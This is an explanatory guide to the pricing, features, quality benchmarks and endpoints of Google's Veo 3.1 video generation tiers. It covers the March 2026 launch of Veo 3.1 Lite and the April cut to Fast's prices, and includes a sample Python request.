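# Veo 3.1 Lite pricing and the Veo 3.1 Fast price cut

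## What Google announced in March 2026

Veo is Google's line of video generation models, which turn a written description or a still image into a short clip with sound. Veo 3.1 already had two tiers, standard Veo 3.1 (which Google calls simply "Veo 3.1") and the less expensive Veo 3.1 Fast. On March 31, 2026, Google added a third and cheapest tier, Veo 3.1 Lite, with rates starting at five cents per second of video. It also said it would cut the price of Fast on April 7.

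The offer was for developers who build video generation into their own apps and websites. By the end of September, Google's documentation listed an October shutdown date for all three models in one of the two places where Google sells them. A buyer in December 2026 therefore has to check whether a model is still on sale before looking at its price.

### What a developer pays for

A video generation model learns from existing footage what scenes look like and how they move, then generates new footage from a description, called a prompt. Most current models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the prompt to guide each step, until a coherent clip is left. Google's guide for programmers, *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, includes a sample prompt that describes a close-up of two people staring at a cryptic drawing by torchlight, with a line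 for the man to murmur and another for the woman to whisper. Veo 3.1 generates the picture, voices and other sounds together. A single clip can last up to eight seconds, or 192 frames at 24 frames per second.

The public mostly uses Veo through apps. Li's *Google commits to video generation, announces Veo 3.1 Lite* lists YouTube Shorts, Google Photos, Google Vids, the Gemini app and Flow, a dedicated video tool. People can make videos in these apps without ever seeing a per-second rate.

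A developer uses an API instead. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed way for one program to send requests to another, usually over the internet. In the sample code in Google's guide, the developer's program sends a request to an endpoint, which is an address plus a model name. The request includes the prompt, any settings and a key that identifies the account. The clip takes time to make, so Google's server first returns a job name. The program checks every ten seconds until the job has finished, then downloads the clip as a video file. The model name in the request determines the tier, with `veo-3.1-generate-preview` for standard Veo 3.1 and `veo-3.1-lite-generate-preview` for Lite.

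Google charges by the second of video generated, at a rate that depends on the tier and on the resolution, the number of pixels in each frame. At five cents a second, an eight-second clip costs 40 cents. A developer whose app's users make 10,000 such clips pays $4,000, and every further cent on the rate adds $800. A difference of a few cents can therefore determine whether the developer's product makes money, though it matters little to a consumer on a flat monthly plan.

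### Two places to buy, and what "preview" means

Google sells Veo to developers through the Gemini API and Agent Platform. The Gemini API lets outside programs call Google's models, and it comes with AI Studio, a website for testing models and managing billing. Agent Platform, whose full name is Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, is Google Cloud's service for businesses that use AI models. It was called Vertex AI until April 2026. The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026) covered the change as a renaming. Older instructions that mention Vertex AI refer to the same service.

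The same model can be at different release stages in the two places. Google usually releases a model first as a preview. Developers can use and pay for it, but Google warns on its pricing page that preview models may change before they become stable and have stricter rate limits. Preview status doesn't rule out commercial use, and Google Cloud lets customers use preview models in production under its terms for products that are not yet generally available.

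The next stage is general availability, when Google offers the model for production use and publishes a lifecycle for it. Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines deprecation as the announcement that support is ending and that a shutdown will follow. Shutdown means that Google has turned the model off and the endpoint no longer exists, so a program that still calls it gets no video.

Google gave less notice before retiring the generally available Veo 3 models than before retiring the Veo 3 preview names, though general availability ought to bring longer notice. According to the Gemini API release notes (Google, 2026), users of the preview names had four weeks, from October 15 to November 12, 2025, while users of the generally available models had fifteen days, from June 15 to June 30, 2026. General availability is still useful because a stable model should not change while developers rely on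 it, but developers should not read it as a promise of long notice before retirement.

Google Cloud says the retirement dates on its model pages apply only to Agent Platform, and that a model may remain available through the Gemini API after those dates. For example, the preview name for standard Veo 3.1 had a discontinuation date of April 2, 2026 on Agent Platform, but in June Google was still recommending that name to Gemini API users.

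### From Veo 3 to Lite

Most of the dates below come from Google's release notes for the Gemini API, and the dates for Agent Platform come from Google Cloud's model pages. "The Fast price cut" means the reduction in Veo 3.1 Fast prices that Google announced with Veo 3.1 Lite.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 17, 2025 | Veo 3 enters the Gemini API in preview and brings video with sound |
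| July 31, 2025 | Veo 3 Fast follows, also in preview |
| September 9, 2025 | Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast become generally available, at lower prices |
| October 15, 2025 | Standard Veo 3.1 and Fast enter preview |
| November 17, 2025 | Both become generally available on Agent Platform |
| January 13, 2026 | Google adds 4K output, with four times the pixels of 1080p |
| March 31, 2026 | Lite enters the Gemini API in preview |
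| April 2, 2026 | Lite enters Agent Platform, also in preview |
| April 7, 2026 | The price of Fast falls |
| June 30, 2026 | Google shuts down Veo 2 and Veo 3, and releases Gemini Omni Flash in preview |

Veo 3.1 added features to Veo 3 at the same price. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025) announced three new controls. Developers could supply up to three reference images to keep a character or style consistent between shots. They could give the model a first and last frame and have it generate the transition. They could also extend a clip from its final second, and repeat this to make a video of a minute or more. Promise Studios, a film studio and early customer, was using the model for storyboards and for previsualization, the rough version of a scene that a director makes before shooting it.

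Veo 3.1 Lite was Google's first Veo tier whose main attraction was its price. Google had sold a standard and a Fast version since the summer of 2025, and had already lowered prices once, when Veo 3 became generally available. Lite also does less than the other tiers. It can't produce 4K output or extend clips, according to its documentation page, *Veo 3.1 Lite preview*.

### The post of March 31

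In *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*, Google wrote that Lite costs less than half as much as Fast and runs at the same speed. According to the price list, the cost comparison holds only for some resolutions and dates. Lite generates landscape or portrait video from text or an image, at 720p or 1080p (720 or 1,080 pixels high in landscape). Clips last four, six or eight seconds, and shorter clips cost less.

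Google recommended the model for "high-volume video applications". An app can reach high volume because many users each want a clip or because a few users make many attempts. The post includes a demonstration app in which someone refines a video over several attempts, and Google's release notes from the same day list rapid iteration as a purpose of the model. A low rate helps in both cases, but in the second the saving depends on how many attempts a usable clip takes, and Google published no figure for that.

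Google offered Lite only on the paid tier of the Gemini API and AI Studio, although it gives developers limited free access to some of its text models. Android Authority's *Google introduces a new video generation model as OpenAI shutters Sora app* (2026) noted that Lite was missing from the Gemini app, so consumers could not use it. The announcement came days after OpenAI had said it would close its Sora app. Google ended its post by promising more video updates for developers.

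Google's post gives no dollar prices for Lite or for Fast after the cut, and refers readers to the documentation for both. Android Authority printed Fast's old rates for 1080p and 4K as the new ones, while The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half* had the correct table. Google says Lite runs at "the same speed" as Fast but gives no time in seconds, so developers can't tell from the post whether either model will produce a clip within, say, a minute.

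Google does not specify how the three tiers differ in quality, as The Decoder noted, and this is the announcement's most important omission. If Lite matched Fast in quality as well as speed, at less than half the price, the only reasons to buy Fast would be the features that Lite lacks. That may be nearly true for simple clips. It seems more likely that Lite gives up something in the picture, motion or sound, but the announcement includes no benchmark scores, side-by-side comparisons or viewer preference rates. Google promises "high-fidelity video generation" on its model page, which could describe any of the three tiers. To compare quality, a buyer has to run the same prompts through two tiers.

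The post omits two smaller details, which could mislead a hurried reader. It does not say that Lite was a preview, although Google's release notes from the same day do. It also does not mention that Lite's clips include sound, which Android Authority reported.

### What a buyer has to settle in December 2026

Eight months later, the main uncertainty is whether the three models still run in the Gemini API. On September 30, 2026, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, recorded that Google had listed a shutdown date of October 22, 2026 for the preview names of standard Veo 3.1, Fast and Lite, which previously had none. The listing is strong evidence that Google planned the shutdown but weaker evidence that it happened, since companies sometimes postpone shutdowns. Google's release notes don't show whether it did. They had no entry on the shutdown up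 to October 13, and the entries from October 27 to December 3 in the copy kept by Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) don't mention Veo. The safe assumption is that the preview names have stopped working, which can be checked with one test request.

Agent Platform, by contrast, still seems to offer Veo. An entry of November 11 in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) introduces a new label for requests to Veo, which would make little sense if Google had withdrawn the model there. In the same month, Google DeepMind, which developed the model, still described it on its product page, *Veo 3.1*, as "our leading video generation model". That page is marketing copy and may be out of date, so the release note is stronger evidence.

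Anyone who means to use Veo 3.1 now, or to decide against it, has these questions to answer, and each depends partly on the ones before it:

1. What does a second of video cost in each tier and at each resolution, and how much did the April cut change?
2. Which tier can do the job? A project that needs 4K or longer scenes rules out Lite, whatever it costs.
3. Which endpoint still works, and on what terms does Google offer it?
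4. What will the whole project cost once the budget includes the clips that nobody keeps, and how can a developer check the bill against the estimate?
5. Is Veo 3.1 still the right choice beside Gemini Omni Flash, the newer Google model that generates and edits video, and beside the models of other companies?
6. What was Google trying to achieve with a third tier and a price cut in the same week or so, and how far should a business rely on low prices from a supplier that replaces its models this fast?

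## Reading the price list

In April 2026, Google changed the rates for only one Veo 3.1 tier, Fast. The table lists rates in US dollars per second of video with sound.

| Tier | Resolution | Before April 7, 2026 | From April 7, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 720p | $0.05 | $0.05 | none |
| Lite | 1080p | $0.08 | $0.08 | none |
| Fast | 720p | $0.15 | $0.10 | down 33% |
| Fast | 1080p | $0.15 | $0.12 | down 20% |
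| Fast | 4K | $0.35 | $0.30 | down 14% |
| Standard | 720p | $0.40 | $0.40 | none |
| Standard | 1080p | $0.40 | $0.40 | none |
| Standard | 4K | $0.60 | $0.60 | none |

Lite has no 4K row because it can't produce 4K. The April 7 rates are the most recent, and Google Cloud still listed them for Agent Platform on November 30, 2026.

Google cut the price of Fast by five cents at 720p and 4K, and by three cents at 1080p. Before the cut, Fast cost the same at 720p and 1080p. Now 1080p costs 20% more than 720p on Fast and 60% more on Lite, while on standard Veo 3.1 the two still cost the same.

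Tier usually affects price more than resolution does. A second of 4K video from Fast costs 30 cents, which is less than a second of 720p from standard Veo 3.1. The cheaper tiers are closer in price. Lite at 1080p costs two cents less per second than Fast at 720p, so a developer choosing between them has to judge whether viewers would notice the higher resolution more than whatever Fast does better.

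### Is Lite less than half the price of Fast?

Dividing Lite's rate by Fast's rate at the same resolution tests Google's claim of "less than 50% of the cost of Veo 3.1 Fast".

On launch day, Lite cost 33% as much as Fast at 720p, so the claim that it cost less than half as much was true at that resolution. At 1080p it cost 53% as much, so the claim was narrowly false. Google charged 8 cents, and the rate needed to be below 7.5 cents. A developer who made equal amounts of video at the two resolutions would have paid 43% as much with Lite, so the claim was fair as an average.

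Google compared Lite with Fast at the prices of the day, but didn't say that the ratio depended on resolution. The ratio went out of date a week later, when Google cut the price of Fast. Lite has since cost exactly half as much as Fast at 720p and 67% as much at 1080p, or 59% for an even mix of the two.

For budgeting, the difference in cents is more useful than the ratio. Switching from Fast to Lite saved ten cents a second at 720p before the cut and saves five now. At 1080p, the saving fell from seven cents a second to four. A decision to switch based on launch-day prices is worth recalculating, because about half of the expected saving has gone.

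### The rates in December 2026

Google's price pages confirm that the cut took effect. On March 26, five days before the announcement, Google listed Fast in the Gemini API at 15 cents, and 35 cents for 4K. By May 10, Google listed it at 10 and 12 cents, and 30 cents for 4K. The exact date, April 7, comes from the announcement.

In its post, Google mentioned only Veo 3.1 Fast, but by May 10 it had also cut the price of the older Veo 3 Fast to the same rates, less than two months before shutting that model down. It left Veo 2, which has no sound, at 35 cents per second, seven times the price of Lite at 720p with sound.

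The Gemini API rates had not changed again by October 11, when Google still listed all three tiers of Veo 3.1. If Google kept to the October 22 shutdown date that Tech Dev Notes recorded, these were the last Gemini API prices for Veo 3.1.

A buyer in December should therefore work from the Agent Platform list. On November 30, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* had the same rates for video with sound as the Gemini API had in October. Several of Google's text models have introductory prices that end on December 31, 2026, and some of those prices will double. Google Cloud lists no end date for the Veo rates, though they could still change.

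Four details of the price lists can mislead a reader:

- **The unit.** Google Cloud now gives the Veo rates per "1 count". For Veo, one count is one second of video. In August Google Cloud had printed the same figures as prices per second, which was clearer. A similar confusion led a developer to ask on Google's forum, in *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*, whether standard Veo 3.1 cost $0.40 per video or $0.40 per second. It costs $0.40 per second, so an eight-second clip costs $3.20.
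- **Old models.** Google Cloud leaves retired models in the list. Veo 3 Fast was still there on November 30, although Google Cloud had given it a retirement date of June 30 on its model page. A price in the list is therefore weak evidence that a model is still on sale, and the model page is the place to check.
- **Free use.** In a note on the Gemini API price page, Google describes AI Studio as free of charge, but that doesn't extend to Veo.
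- **Discounts.** Google charges half price for many of its text and image models when customers submit requests in batches and can wait for the results. Neither list has a batch rate for Veo, so a developer who can wait until tomorrow for a clip should budget for the full rate.

Google also warns that its prices in the Gemini API and on Agent Platform may differ. They matched for Veo 3.1 with sound, but Google listed Veo 2 at 35 cents in the Gemini API in May and at 50 cents on Agent Platform in August. For customers who pay in a currency other than dollars, Google Cloud charges the price it lists in that currency.

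### What sound costs

Some buyers don't need the sound that comes with a Veo clip. An advertiser may add music and a voice-over later, and a website may play its background video muted.

In the Gemini API, Google listed only a price for video with sound, which it called the default, and gave no lower rate for silent video. On Agent Platform it has two rates for each tier and resolution, one for "Video + Audio generation" and one for "Video generation". These were the rates on November 30, 2026:

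| Tier | Resolution | With sound | Silent | Saving without sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 720p | $0.05 | $0.03 | 40% |
| Lite | 1080p | $0.08 | $0.05 | 38% |
| Fast | 720p | $0.10 | $0.08 | 20% |
| Fast | 1080p | $0.12 | $0.10 | 17% |
| Fast | 4K | $0.30 | $0.25 | 17% |
| Standard | 720p or 1080p | $0.40 | $0.20 | 50% |
| Standard | 4K | $0.60 | $0.40 | 33% |

The lowest price for any Veo video is three cents a second, for silent 720p video from Lite. The lower rates apply only when the model generates the video without sound, so removing the soundtrack from a finished clip doesn't reduce the price.

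Sound adds 20 cents a second to standard Veo 3.1 at every resolution, but only two to five cents to Fast and two or three cents to Lite. The list includes no explanation for the difference. The cost of generating sound seems unlikely to account for it alone, since a second of speech is equally long in every tier. Google may charge what it thinks buyers of the most expensive tier will pay, or the standard model may use a much more demanding method for sound.

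Leaving out sound narrows the price gap between standard Veo 3.1 and Fast. At 720p, standard costs four times as much as Fast with sound and two and a half times as much without it. At 1080p, the ratio falls from more than three to two. A studio that records its own soundtrack and ruled out standard Veo 3.1 because of the 40-cent rate may want to reconsider it at 20 cents.

The silent rates also affect whether Google's "less than 50%" claim holds. Silent 720p video costs 38% as much from Lite as from Fast, so the claim is still true at that resolution in December. At 1080p, Lite costs exactly half as much, so the claim is not true.

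### How the rates fell

The April cut was the second in seven months, and the first was much larger. The Decoder's *Google Veo 3 adds 1080p, 9:16 video, and drops prices by half* (2025) lists Veo 3's launch prices and the September 2025 reductions. Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut* (2025) lists the same figures for video with sound.

The next table lists prices for each tier at 720p with sound. The first two rows cover Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast, and the rest cover Veo 3.1.

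| Date | Standard | Fast | Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $0.75 | $0.40 | – |
| September 2025 | $0.40 | $0.15 | – |
| October 2025 | $0.40 | $0.15 | – |
| March 31, 2026 | $0.40 | $0.15 | $0.05 |
| April 7, 2026 | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| November 30, 2026 | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.05 |

In September 2025 Google cut the standard Veo 3 rate by 47% and the Fast rate by 63%. It cut the price of silent video by 60% in both tiers, from 50 cents to 20 for Veo 3 and from 25 cents to 10 for Veo 3 Fast. Google's announcement included a sample prompt in which a rock climber says that "Veo 3 is now like 50% cheaper", which is about right for the standard rate but understates the cut to the Fast rate.

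Only Fast's price has fallen since then, by 33% at 720p and 20% at 1080p. The standard rate hasn't changed, so buyers who went from Veo 3 to Veo 3.1 got a newer model for the same 40 cents. Lite is still at its launch price. Compared with July 2025 prices, Fast is down 75% and standard is down 47%.

The gap between the tiers has widened as a result. In July 2025, a second of standard video with sound cost a little under twice as much as a second of Fast video. After the September cut it cost 2.7 times as much, and since April it has cost four times as much at 720p. It costs eight times as much as Lite. Using a more expensive tier than the job needs now wastes a much larger share of the money than it used to.

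The lowest price for a second of Veo video with sound in the Gemini API fell 93%, from 75 cents in mid-July 2025 to five cents at the end of March 2026. Most of that drop came from the new, cheaper tiers, so the 47% fall in the standard rate is a better measure of how much cheaper Google has made its best Veo video.

The April cut probably did not lower the price of silent 1080p video on Veo 3.1 Fast, which is now ten cents a second. Veo 3 Fast cost the same without sound after September 2025, and Fortin and colleagues announced Veo 3.1 at the same price as Veo 3. If the silent rate was still ten cents just before the April cut, the whole three-cent reduction at 1080p came from the charge for sound, which fell from five cents to two. At 720p, the price with sound fell by five cents, three from the charge for sound and two from the charge for the picture.

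## Choosing a tier by what it can do

In the Gemini API, Fast and standard Veo 3.1 can output 4K video and extend clips, but Lite can't do either. Google's feature tables list Fast and standard in a single column, with no differences between them. Needing 4K or clip extension therefore rules out Lite, but no listed feature is a reason to pay for standard instead of Fast.

The first four columns below follow Google's Gemini API guide. The last column lists differences in Google Cloud's documentation for Agent Platform. These differences matter more in December because the Gemini API names have probably stopped working.

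| Feature | Standard | Fast | Lite | Agent Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 720p, 1080p, 4K | 720p, 1080p, 4K | 720p, 1080p | No 4K listed for Fast |
| Clip length in seconds | 4, 6 or 8 | 4, 6 or 8 | 4, 6 or 8 | |
| Aspect ratio | 16:9 or 9:16 | 16:9 or 9:16 | 16:9 or 9:16 | |
| Sound | Always on | Always on | Always on | Optional |
| Text input | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Image input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Marked unsupported for Lite |
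| First and last frame | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Reference images | Up to 3 | Up to 3 | Unclear | |
| Extending a clip | Yes, at 720p | Yes, at 720p | No | Up to 4K |
| Videos per request | 1 | 1 | 1 | Up to 4 |

### What each feature is for

Resolution determines how large a screen a clip can fill before it looks soft. Drafts and phone feeds rarely need more than 720p, while 4K suits large displays and shots that editors want to crop afterwards. A team that likes Lite but needs 4K could upscale its finished clips. In *Introducing Veo 3.1 Lite and a new Veo upscaling capability*, Gupta (2026) announced a Google Cloud tool that upscales video from Veo, other models or cameras to 1080p or 4K. In April the tool was in private preview, so most customers could not yet use it.

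Four- and six-second clips suit loops, cutaways and quick drafts, but the Gemini API offers them only at 720p. Clips at 1080p or 4K must last eight seconds. Google's launch post advertised Lite's three lengths "with cost adjusting accordingly" but didn't mention this limit. A developer who wants four-second loops at 1080p must pay for eight seconds and discard half. Google Cloud lists no such rule for Agent Platform. However, Vercel, whose software relays developers' requests to Google's models, mentions the shorter lengths only for 720p in its instructions for standard Veo 3.1. Replicate, which resells Lite, also requires eight seconds at 1080p.

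Landscape video (16:9) fits televisions and most websites, and portrait (9:16) fits phones. No tier makes square video, so anyone who needs it has to crop.

Sound matters most when people in the clip speak. Developers can include dialogue in the prompt by putting it in quotation marks. In the Gemini API, a problem with the soundtrack sometimes stops the whole clip from generating. Agent Platform customers can turn sound off and pay the rate for silent video.

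A text prompt can be up to 1,024 tokens long, or several hundred words, which is plenty for one shot. Developers can also supply an image as the video's opening frame, which suits a shop that wants to animate its product photographs.

Adding a last frame is useful for transitions, such as an empty room that fills with furniture, and for clips that must end on an exact image.

Unlike a first frame, reference images let the model compose the shot. They suit a series with a recurring character, or a brand whose product must look the same in every advertisement. Clips with reference images must last eight seconds. According to Vercel, a request to standard Veo 3.1 can't combine them with fixed frames, and Vercel's software ignores the reference images if a developer sends both.

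Extension is for scenes that run longer than eight seconds without a cut. A voice doesn't carry over well unless it is audible in the last second of the original clip. In the Gemini API, extension works only on clips that Veo generated, and only at 720p. Agent Platform accepts clips at up to 4K, according to Google Cloud's *Extend videos*, but its length limit is stricter. The input must be 1 to 30 seconds long, and each extension adds seven seconds. An eight-second clip can therefore grow to 36 seconds in four steps, and is then too long to extend again. Google Cloud lists the Veo models that support extension on Agent Platform, and readers can check that list for Lite.

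As a partial substitute, Lite users in the Gemini API can use the final frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. The picture will match at the join, but a still frame doesn't show how fast anything was moving or what a voice sounded like, so the method probably works better for a slow landscape than for a conversation.

Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* lists scene extension and last-frame control among the reasons to choose Veo 3.1 over the newer Gemini Omni Flash. Lite supports only the second of these, so Lite customers have less reason than others to stay with Veo.

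Getting several videos from one request helps people who like to pick from variations. It saves some programming but no money, since Google charges for every second of video it generates.

Google's restrictions on showing people are the same for all three tiers, so paying for standard Veo 3.1 doesn't lift them. Clips that start from an image can show only adults. In the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, clips made from text alone are also limited to adults.

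### Where Google's documents conflict

Google Cloud's Agent Platform model page marks image input as "Not supported" for Lite, but also gives a maximum size of 20 MB for images that Lite turns into video. Lite probably does accept images. Google announced it with image-to-video, and Replicate accepts both a starting image and a last frame for it. GMI Cloud, another reseller, includes both images in a sample request that uses Lite's Agent Platform name.

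On the same page, Google Cloud lists 4K output only for standard Veo 3.1. Google's Gemini API guide also lists it for Fast, and Google Cloud's own price list has a 4K rate for Fast, so the omission is most likely a mistake. Google Cloud also marks audio "Not supported" for all three tiers, although it charges for sound and Gupta wrote that all three generate it. That entry may refer to audio files that customers supply.

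Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether Lite accepts reference images. Google marks them as unavailable for Lite in one row of its Gemini API guide, but elsewhere in the guide it says that Lite clips must last eight seconds "when using reference images" and sets a rule for showing people in such clips. On Lite's own page, Google lists only 4K and extension as missing. Replicate's length rule for Lite covers 1080p but not reference images, which is weak evidence that Lite doesn't accept them. Until a test request succeeds, it is safer to assume that it doesn't.

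Google's feature table includes video input for standard and Fast but not for Lite, so the "editing" that Google also advertises on Lite's page probably doesn't mean editing existing footage.

You can answer each of these questions for a particular endpoint with one request. At the Agent Platform rates, an eight-second clip with sound costs $0.40 with Lite at 720p and $2.40 with Fast at 4K.

### How much quality the higher tiers add

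Lite comes closer to Fast in quality than the difference in price suggests. On April 8, the day after it cut the price of Fast, Google published a comparison in *Veo 3.1 Lite* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model card that briefly describes the model and how Google tested it. Lite had a win rate of 54.6% against Fast on 1,000 text prompts and 47.2% on 646 prompts that included an image.

If each prompt counted as one vote and there were no ties, the margin of error would be about three points for text and four for images. Lite's lead on text would then be small but real, and the image result could be a tie. Google DeepMind doesn't explain in this card who judged the clips or how it treated ties, and refers readers to the Veo 3 card. It also sells both models, so it had an interest in the result.

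Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, provides independent evidence. Its voters compare two videos made from the same prompt or image, without knowing which models made them, and choose the one they prefer. The company converts the votes into Elo ratings, and the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one to the other. The text-to-video results are from its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, and the image-to-video results are from its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The dates below are approximate, and the ± figures are 95% ranges.

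| Test | Tier | Elo rating | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video, mid-2026 | Standard | 1,094 ± 9 | 6,134 |
| | Fast | 1,089 ± 9 | 5,080 |
| | Lite | 1,075 ± 10 | 4,764 |
| Image to video, August 2026 | Standard | 1,084 ± 7 | 8,428 |
| | Fast | 1,073 ± 6 | 14,162 |
| | Lite | 1,068 ± 7 | 7,732 |

The order is the same in both tests, but the gaps are small. By the usual Elo formula, standard's 19-point lead over Lite for text prompts means that voters would choose it about 53% of the time, compared with about 52% for images. Fast would beat Lite about 52% of the time for text and 51% for images. The ranges for Fast and Lite overlap in both tests, so their order is uncertain. Standard's lead over Lite is statistically more secure, but few customers would notice it, and standard costs five times as much at 1080p.

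Google DeepMind found Lite ahead of Fast on text prompts, but Artificial Analysis found it slightly behind. Different prompts or judges could explain the disagreement. Because the gap changes direction between tests, it is probably too small to justify choosing Fast for its average quality.

More recent tests cover Fast and standard but not Lite. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a newer ranking from about October 2026, uses only votes from evaluators the company has vetted. It rates standard at 1,028 and Fast at 1,017, with ranges of 17 and 15 points. These ratings can't be compared with the older ones because the scale has a different reference point, but the gap between the two tiers is again 11 points.

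*Sci-VBench* (2026), a benchmark from August, tests whether models can generate video that requires scientific knowledge and reasoning. On 150 examples, human judges gave the standard tier an average of 2.80 and Fast 2.79. Automatic scoring put Fast slightly ahead, at 3.00 to 2.98. The human judges did rate weaker models lower, giving the open-source LongCat-Video an average of 2.27. The researchers did not test Lite.

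Arena (2026), another site that ranks models by users' votes, ranked standard Veo 3.1 15th out of 51 text-to-video models on December 1. Neither Fast nor Lite was in the top 15, so the top 15 doesn't show how far they trail standard.

Gupta recommends standard Veo 3.1 for "final production cuts", Fast for ordinary production, and Lite for high volume and rapid iteration. The votes only slightly support this ranking by quality, but they don't refute it, because voters picked which of two clips they preferred without judging whether either was good enough to use. An advertiser may reject a clip over one misspelled label that a voter would overlook. The tests also start from a text prompt or a single image, so they are little help in judging features such as reference images, last frames or extensions.

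### Speed

There is much less evidence on speed. Google says Lite runs at the same speed as Fast but gives no timings, and Gupta says only that Fast is faster than standard. In its Gemini API guide, Google gives one range for all Veo requests, from 11 seconds to six minutes at peak hours, and says higher resolutions take longer.

That range is too wide to plan around. An app that makes users wait for a clip might be pleasant at 11 seconds but useless at six minutes, and the time of day could affect the wait more than the tier does. Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons* charts generation times for video APIs, using a five-second clip at 720p or the closest available settings. No Veo 3.1 tier offers five-second clips, so a Veo timing there would be for a slightly different length. Developers should measure waiting times on their own endpoint, at the resolution and times of day their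 users need.

### How to decide

Required features should come first, because they can rule out a tier before anyone spends money on tests.

1. List the features that the project can't do without. If it needs 4K, rule out Lite. Rule it out for extension too, unless Google Cloud lists it as supported on Agent Platform. If the project needs reference images, rule out Lite unless a test request succeeds. Anyone who plans to buy 4K video from Fast on Agent Platform should also send one test request.
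2. Take about 50 prompts from the real project, including difficult ones with dialogue, hands or product labels. Run them through the cheapest remaining tier and the next one up, at the same resolution and length. For Lite and Fast, 100 eight-second clips at 720p with sound cost $60. The same prompt gives a different clip each time, so one bad result says little about a tier.
3. Hide the tier names and mix up the clips. Ask the person who will approve the finished work to mark each one "keep" or "reject", and record how long each took to generate.
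4. Compare the number of clips kept. With 50 from each tier, a difference of fewer than about ten could easily be chance. In that case, take the cheaper tier.

For most projects, this means testing Lite against Fast. Standard is worth testing too if Fast also produces too few usable clips, or if the work is valuable enough that a slight improvement would justify the higher price.

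## Calling the right endpoint

Each Veo 3.1 model has one name in the Gemini API and another on Agent Platform, so a program has to send the name for the platform it calls. A new project in December 2026 has to use the Agent Platform name, which ends in `-001`.

| Tier | Platform | Model name | Status | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agent Platform | `veo-3.1-generate-001` | Generally available | May 4, 2027 or later |
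| Fast | Agent Platform | `veo-3.1-fast-generate-001` | Generally available | May 4, 2027 or later |
| Lite | Agent Platform | `veo-3.1-lite-generate-001` | Preview | None listed |
| Standard | Gemini API | `veo-3.1-generate-preview` | Probably shut down | October 22, 2026 |
| Fast | Gemini API | `veo-3.1-fast-generate-preview` | Probably shut down | October 22, 2026 |
| Lite | Gemini API | `veo-3.1-lite-generate-preview` | Probably shut down | October 22, 2026 |

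The Agent Platform rows show what Google Cloud listed in early December. "May 4, 2027 or later" means Google could retire the models as soon as May 4, which is five months away. Google may keep them running longer, but a product that has to work next summer needs a plan for replacing them.

Google can withdraw a preview at short notice, so Lite's lack of an end date doesn't mean it will last longer. Lite is still a preview despite the `-001` in its name. That suffix may mean that developers won't have to change the name if Google makes the model generally available.

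Google gave only 22 days' notice of the October 22 shutdown date in the Gemini API. Tech Dev Notes recorded that the same update added a version of Gemini Omni Flash to the entries for the three models, presumably as the replacement. Developers who watched only the release notes could easily have missed the date.

On November 29, oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* (2026), a Japanese list of model retirements compiled from the companies' own pages, had no Veo 3.1 name among the shutdowns due by early February. This is consistent with a shutdown, but also with Google having postponed it without setting a new date. A four-second test with Lite at 720p would show whether the name still works, and costs 20 cents if it does.

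### From request to finished file

The Python program below follows the procedure in Google's guide for the Gemini API. It asks Lite for a four-second portrait clip.

```python
import time
from google import genai

client = genai.Client(api_key="YOUR_KEY")

job = client.models.generate_videos(
    model="veo-3.1-lite-generate-preview",
    prompt="A red kite circles over a wet street. Distant traffic.",
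    config={"aspect_ratio": "9:16",
            "resolution": "720p",
            "duration_seconds": 4},
)

while not job.done:
    time.sleep(10)
    job = client.operations.get(job)

clip = job.response.generated_videos[0].video
client.files.download(file=clip)
clip.save("kite.mp4")
```

To change tier, replace the line that begins with `model=`. For Fast, it becomes:

```python
    model="veo-3.1-fast-generate-preview",
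```

The rest can stay the same as long as the new tier supports the settings.

Running the program on Agent Platform takes a few more changes. The client needs a Google Cloud project and a region instead of a key from AI Studio, and the model needs its `-001` name:

```python
client = genai.Client(vertexai=True,
                      project="my-project",
                      location="us-central1")
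```

The `vertexai` setting dates from before Google renamed the service, so developers with a recent version of the library should check whether the setting's name has changed. They also need to remove the line that calls `client.files.download`, because it works only with the Gemini API. Agent Platform either returns the video in the finished job, in which case the `save` line still works, or puts it in a Cloud Storage bucket specified in the request.

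Google calls the background job an operation, and checking on it repeatedly is called polling. When the job ends, its `done` field becomes true and the response contains the video or a link to it.

Polling every ten seconds is fine for overnight work but can be slow for an app with a user waiting. If a clip took 11 seconds, the shortest time Google states, this program wouldn't detect that it was finished until the second check, at about 20 seconds. If it took six minutes, the longest stated time, the program would check about 36 times.

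Since May 4, 2026, the Gemini API has offered webhooks as an alternative to polling. The developer gives Google the address of their own server, and Google sends a message there when the job ends. *Reduce friction and latency for long-running jobs with Webhooks in Gemini API* (Loher and Harrirou, 2026) presents webhooks as a replacement for polling in jobs that can take minutes or hours. According to Google's *Webhooks*, a developer can set up one static webhook for a whole project or use dynamic webhooks for individual requests. Wilson, writing for the webhook company Hookdeck, says the message for a finished video is named `video.generated`. It includes a file ID and a link but not the video, so the program still has to fetch the file. Google describes webhooks as a Gemini API feature, so a developer using Agent Platform should plan to poll.

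In the Gemini API, Google deletes a generated video after two days. An extended clip counts as a new video with its own two-day limit. Google's sample code for direct web requests sends the API key again to download the file. An app should therefore download the clip to its own storage and serve it from there, rather than pass Google's link to its users. On Agent Platform, a clip in the customer's own bucket stays there until the customer deletes it.

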